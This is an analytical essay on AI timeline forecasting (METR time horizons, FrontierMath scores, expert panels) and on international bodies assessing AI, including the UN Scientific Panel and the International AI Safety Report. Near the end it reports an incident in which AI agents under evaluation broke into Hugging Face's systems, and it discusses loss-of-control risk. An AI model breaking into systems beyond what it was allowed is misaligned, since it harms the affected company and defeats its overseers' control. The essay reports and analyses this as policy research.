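A small field of AI forecasting has formed since 2021. It has specialised organisations and regular measurements, and its members publish forecasts that others can score. It is closer to the election modelling Karnofsky had in mind than to an academic discipline.

Epoch AI, a research group, tracks the computing power and money that go into AI, and runs difficult tests of what models can do. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures "time horizons". It records how long a human expert needs for various software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. These horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019. The time horizon comes close to the steadily changing quantity that Karnofsky wanted to project, but forecasters disagree about what it implies. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026)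 says that forecasting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what horizon, if any, would amount to fully automated coding.

The Forecasting Research Institute studies forecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's largest project, a regular survey of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff of AI companies. The institute also surveys the public and "superforecasters", who have unusually accurate records on geopolitical questions. Narayanan co-wrote the paper, so at least one prominent critic of probability estimates about AI is helping to collect them.

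Murphy and colleagues found only small and rarely statistically significant differences between the panel's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts too. This supports Karnofsky's view that no single profession is the authority on the question, but it also suggests that a broader mix of professions would not have changed the answer much.

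Very few people specialise in AI timelines. METR (2025) and the institute consulted eight "AI forecasting domain experts" and ten superforecasters for a pilot survey on how AI might speed up its own development. Some of the work may soon need fewer people. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Researchers have not yet established how well these systems answer conditional questions, such as what would happen if a particular party won. Governments need answers to conditional questions when choosing between policies.

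Outside review is patchy. Three academics reviewed Davidson's report, and the 2023 survey of researchers did not appear in a journal until October 2025. Sarma and colleagues call the field's infrastructure "immature" and want outsiders to test influential forecasting models as rigorously as climate models. They add that forecasters should be independent of the organisations whose future they predict, which is difficult in so small a field. Open Philanthropy helped to fund the expert panel, OpenAI paid for the development of Epoch AI's best-known mathematics test, and Karnofsky now works for an AI developer.

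### Scoring the expert panel

That mathematics test, FrontierMath, is one of the clearest checks on the panel's forecasts. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on it by 2030. In June 2026, after news of an 88% score, AI seemed to have passed this mark four years early.

The two figures cover different problems. According to Digital Applied (2026), a technology site, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored roughly 88% on Tier 4, a separate set of exceptionally difficult problems. Murphy and colleagues define near-complete success using the main set, Tiers 1–3, on which Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro each scored about 87%.

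The main set had also changed since the forecast. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 123 of the problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed five more, leaving 295, according to the changelog on its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page. Scores then rose, probably because the old version had marked some correct answers as wrong. In the extreme case where all 128 problems had a wrong answer on file, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 57% on the version the experts were forecasting. This makes the size of the experts' error uncertain, but not its direction. Todd reports that the best score had reached 94% by September 2026.

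The experts were too cautious about other things as well:

- **Famous problems.** In 2025 the median panellist gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of major open questions in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, which its AI had found.
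- **Software tasks.** In spring 2026 the median expert expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey had even closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

These examples overstate how timid forecasters are. Events in 2026 can show that a forecast for 2030 was too slow, but nobody can show that it was too fast until 2030. Predictions whose date has passed are a fairer test, and their errors have gone both ways. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, described AI automating its own development during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo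 later raised this estimate to about 75%.

### How far estimates still differ

| Forecasters | Event | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus, April 2026 | First "general AI system" | 2032 |
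| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | 2027 |

The median prediction on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, had been 2062 in 2020, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). The expert panel has ended up much closer to Karnofsky's 2021 estimate. Its median member gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, in that case, a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these gives roughly 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, on either side of Karnofsky's 50% by 2060.

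Forecasts differ partly because people define the milestone differently, and a company could automate its research long before anyone automates plumbing. But people who share a definition disagree too. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 prominent researchers from AI companies and leading universities, who agreed that AI might come to improve itself but disagreed about when.

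The earliest date in the table comes from the most recent forecast. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project, gave a 50% chance that before 2029 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. By 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected this in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a round-up of reactions, lists other commentators who have moved their dates earlier and many who remain sceptical.

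The biggest reason for the change was a METR report on Anthropic, published five days earlier. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the test scores of Anthropic's internal models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and METR guessed that AI now accounted for around 80% of the extra speed. Lifland and colleagues concluded that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's contribution, which is roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9.

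In August, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. The group concluded that the model was wrong, but the measurement may have been wrong instead. METR's estimate of the overall speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the assumed difficulty of the test questions. At the bottom of that range, the same calculation attributes a speed-up of only 8% to AI. METR also judged that growth in computing power could not explain the acceleration, but the public version of the report omits the evidence for this, so other forecasters cannot check it.

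## Have proposals for an "IPCC for AI" supplied the missing consensus?

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast to 2027 largely because of a METR report whose public version leaves out some of the evidence. An official panel trusted by both governments and companies might be able to examine such evidence for everyone else. Politicians, academics and AI executives have proposed such panels since 2018, usually modelled on the IPCC, and two international bodies now do part of the job. Neither has tried to reach a consensus on AI timelines.

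### What the proposals asked for

In December 2018, Canada and France announced an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence to guide the responsible adoption of AI, with attention to human rights, inclusion and economic growth. Forecasting advanced AI was not among its main tasks. The United States opposed the plan, partly because it feared slowing innovation. The plan led to the Global Partnership on AI, which 14 countries (including the US) and the European Union launched in June 2020. The partnership ran expert working groups and practical projects. It merged its work with that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in 2024, and never produced anything like an IPCC assessment.

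In July 2023, a proposal by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, came closer to addressing Karnofsky's problem. It described a Commission on Frontier AI that would bring experts together to agree on the opportunities and risks of the most advanced systems. Ho and colleagues argued that governments might need to act before some risks materialise, which is hard without a widely accepted account of how AI could develop. But they doubted that a commission would succeed. They noted that it would have little research on the risks of advanced AI to assess, whereas a recent IPCC report had drawn on 14,000 papers. And if governments nominated the experts, as they do for the IPCC, there would be no robust discipline like climate science to shield the work from political interests. They suggested that the commission hold conferences and publish research agendas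 to encourage more research on these risks. They also thought that smaller, less formal panels might cope better with the pace of change.

Suleyman and Schmidt (2023), in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, were more optimistic and asked for more. Mustafa Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Their Financial Times article appeared two weeks before the first global AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England. They wanted an International Panel on AI Safety to assess the current state of AI and make "evidence-based predictions about what's coming", including where AI models might be in three years. Five others, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined them in a version for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. In that version, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence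 (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) asked for "estimated timelines for technological milestones".

The IPCC has never had to do this, because it projects warming under given emissions without estimating how likely those emissions are. Suleyman and Schmidt also wanted the panel to do no primary research, so its timelines would have had to come from existing work, which in 2023 meant a few surveys and reports of the kind in Karnofsky's table. The Carnegie version partly addresses this by letting the panel help produce measurements where none exist. Some of the people proposing the panel ran AI companies, which again raises Karnofsky's objection to asking oil and solar companies for climate forecasts, although the Carnegie version asked for analysis free of commercial bias.

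### The two bodies that followed

The governments at Bletchley commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner who had also worked on the Commission on Frontier AI proposal. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) in February 2026. The report is meant to synthesise the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them, without recommending policies.

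More than 30 people write the report, and outside specialists review the early drafts. A fuller draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel of experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were among the industry reviewers in 2026. The writers have the final say over the text. They include people with very different expectations of AI, such as Tom Davidson, who devised the semi-informative priors, and Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and leaves out bias, privacy and copyright, which the first edition covered.

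The UN's broader body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Minkara (2026) traces it to a recommendation from the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, which the General Assembly took up in resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Members come from academia, companies, civil society and government, and serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The resolution excludes military matters from the panel's scope.

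The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report*, which covers topics from farming to child safety, on 1 July 2026. A brief on loss of control followed on 21 September. It concerned an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the United Nations (2026), the panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, in time for an intergovernmental meeting in New York that May.

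| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reports | Every six or seven years | About once a year | Once a year, with briefs in between |
| Writers | 234 for the 2021 physical science report | More than 30 | 40 members |
| Governments' role | Nominate authors and approve the summary line by line | Nominate advisers, who comment on a draft | Appoint the members |
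| Final say over the text | Governments for the summary, within limits set by the scientists | The writers | The panel |

Both AI bodies are far quicker than the IPCC. The UN panel held its first meeting on 3 March 2026 and published less than four months later. They save time partly by keeping government delegates away from the text, which also protects the writers from political bargaining. But governments can disown either AI report more easily than an IPCC summary because they didn't approve its text. The United States has even less of a stake in the two reports than most governments. It voted against the UN panel's members, and Bengio and colleagues list China, but not the US, among the countries that nominated advisers.

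The two bodies also overlap. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report. The UN report cites the Safety Report repeatedly. Agreement between the two reports is therefore rather weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

### What they say about timelines

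The Bengio and colleagues report comes closest to a forecast in four scenarios for 2030, which the OECD developed:

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do some tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants that can work on a computer but learn new skills poorly | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
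| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that do many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power on chips |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks, like human-level remote workers | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The fourth scenario would meet many definitions of AGI and probably Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible but give no probabilities. They report "little expert consensus" on which is most likely, and write that researchers cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities will emerge. The scenarios cover such a wide range that almost any outcome by 2030 would be consistent with it.

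The OECD's version of the first scenario has already become less likely. In it, progress reaches fundamental limits soon after 2025, but the UN panel found in July 2026 that improvement had not slowed and might be accelerating. The Safety Report's extrapolations were soon out of date too. It estimated that the longest software tasks AI could complete 80% of the time were about 30 minutes long, and that this length was doubling every seven months. At that rate, AI would take another 18 months to reach three hours, but METR published a result of just over three hours that spring, a few months after the report came out.

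The same chapter does quote some probabilities for specific dates from other people's surveys, including the expert panel's forecast for FrontierMath, which was soon out of date. The small pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether AI might soon advance as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave this a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters 8%. These figures bear directly on timelines, but they come from only a small pilot.

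The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says less. Its section on trajectories gives no dates or probabilities:

- **Short term:** larger models, wide use of models that reason step by step, and early agents that handle real-world tasks.
- **Medium term:** systems that understand cause and effect, networks of cooperating agents, AI in robots, good tools for inspecting how models work, and established rules for governing AI.
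- **Long term:** agents that organise and improve themselves, and exponential acceleration of the technology.

This list mixes predictions about technology with decisions people would have to make, such as establishing rules. It also places self-improving agents in the long term, even though an earlier section of the report notes that developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code and that some forecasters expect the resulting feedback loop to speed up progress. A minister could read "long term" as 2050, while the AI Futures Project expects AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027.

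The panel did quote dated forecasts about the economy, from a large survey of economists, AI researchers, policy specialists and superforecasters. The median economist expected AI to add about 1.2 percentage points a year to US productivity growth by 2030, or 1.9 to 2.0 points if AI advances rapidly. The panel could have reported surveys about AI capabilities in the same way, so the lack of dates for capabilities looks like a choice as much as a gap in the research. Most of the disagreement in the economic survey was between people who assumed the same pace of AI progress, so an agreed timeline for capabilities would not have resolved it.

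The September brief did not add a forecast. According to the United Nations press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel does not predict severe loss of control, but it also does not treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. The brief states that no reliable estimate is available for the likelihood of outcomes as bad as human extinction.

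### The evidence dilemma

Both reports describe an "evidence dilemma", in which AI changes quickly but evidence about its effects takes time to collect. Bengio and colleagues warn that if governments act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. The UN panel cites them for the idea and puts more emphasis on the danger of waiting. At the launch of its report, Secretary-General António Guterres said that the cost of waiting was rising.

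This is very close to Karnofsky's first reason for not waiting, which is that transformative AI might arrive before a mature field does. In 2021 he had to argue for it on a blog, to readers he expected to find the subject too wild. Five years later, two groups of experts from dozens of countries treat a version of it as common ground, which is progress for his side of the argument.

But the reports don't reach his conclusion. His case for early action also depends on how likely early arrival is, and the evidence dilemma covers only the harm from waiting and the downsides of acting. An official who reads both reports will learn that acting and waiting are both risky, but will find no basis for weighing one risk against the other.

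Bengio and colleagues consider it essential to plan for several scenarios. That is good advice for cheap measures that would help in all of them, such as reporting AI incidents, but it is less helpful for expensive ones. A finance ministry thinking of replacing taxes on wages, in case AI takes over most work, would want to know whether the fourth scenario has a 5% or a 40% chance.

### Synthesis or consensus?

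Bommasani argues that AI policy has a good mechanism for collecting and summarising research (evidence synthesis) but none for working out what experts jointly accept (consensus formation). He thinks the Safety Report is the best synthesis available and should remain a synthesis, because producing it already takes more than a hundred people many months. He wants the search for consensus to be organised by NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, which more than 16,000 people attended in 2024.

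A synthesis can simply list four scenarios for AI timelines, but experts trying to form a consensus would have to argue about which is most likely, then state their confidence in the answer. NeurIPS seems a poor place for that argument. Bommasani concedes that the conference depends heavily on industry funding, and Karnofsky complained that people were already relying too much on AI researchers for forecasts outside their expertise.

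The UN panel, which did not exist when Bommasani wrote, fills part of the gap. Its report represents a "broad consensus" among the members, although none of them has to endorse every point. They evidently agree that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it. They have not published an agreed view on how long AI will take to reach any particular level of capability.

In 2024, Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues argued in a Carnegie paper for separate political and scientific tracks. The UN would use its political legitimacy to produce a broad assessment, while an independent group of scientists would examine the risks of advanced AI in depth. This is roughly what has happened. Two reports with different purposes need not contradict each other, and the shared membership makes a split less likely, though Bommasani worries that parallel efforts fragment a consensus.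 The arrangement is weak on AI timelines, which belong to both tracks, because neither group has so far taken responsibility for them.

Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, thinks the UN panel needs both political legitimacy and scientific credibility. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he warns that institutions which lose this balance also lose their authority. Industry ties can upset that balance, and Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it assesses. Such ties don't show that anyone changed a finding. They would matter more if the panel began to publish timelines, since an early date can help an AI company raise money and a late one can help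 it avoid regulation.

Other critics object to how the panel describes AI. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares the panel's definition with earlier official ones. In 2019 the OECD described systems that pursue "human-defined objectives", whereas the UN panel describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" and doesn't mention the people who build them. The panel could fairly reply that its report attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions, as Salvaggio acknowledges, and that it notes private firms make many of those decisions. But the criticism does apply to the panel's list of trajectories, which presents each development as something that simply arrives, although its timing depends partly on what companies decide to build and how much they spend.

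Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, make a similar complaint about the September brief. They see the Hugging Face incident as a failure of security and oversight at a company, and argue that legal liability already gives governments enough reason to act, without any contested claim about catastrophe. That seems right for incidents like this one, and it means that governments can do a good deal without agreeing on timelines. The panel answers that some losses could be too large for a single firm to cover, which would make the threat of a lawsuit a weak deterrent. The strength of that answer depends on how likely such losses are, and the panel has no estimate.

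### Opposition to any such panel

The US government rejects the UN's role altogether. In September 2025 the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the US rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. An American diplomat later called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel has no formal power. Its mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it, and governments can ignore what it publishes. But if Salvaggio is right that official definitions find their way into law, the panel can still shape regulation, so the US objection has some merit. However, a government worried about this would have more influence over the panel by taking part.

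American opposition is a practical problem as well as a diplomatic one. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that US institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world. The panel also acknowledges that government experts mostly see only the test data that developers choose to share. The panel's report contains nothing comparable to METR's study of how much AI is speeding up work inside Anthropic.
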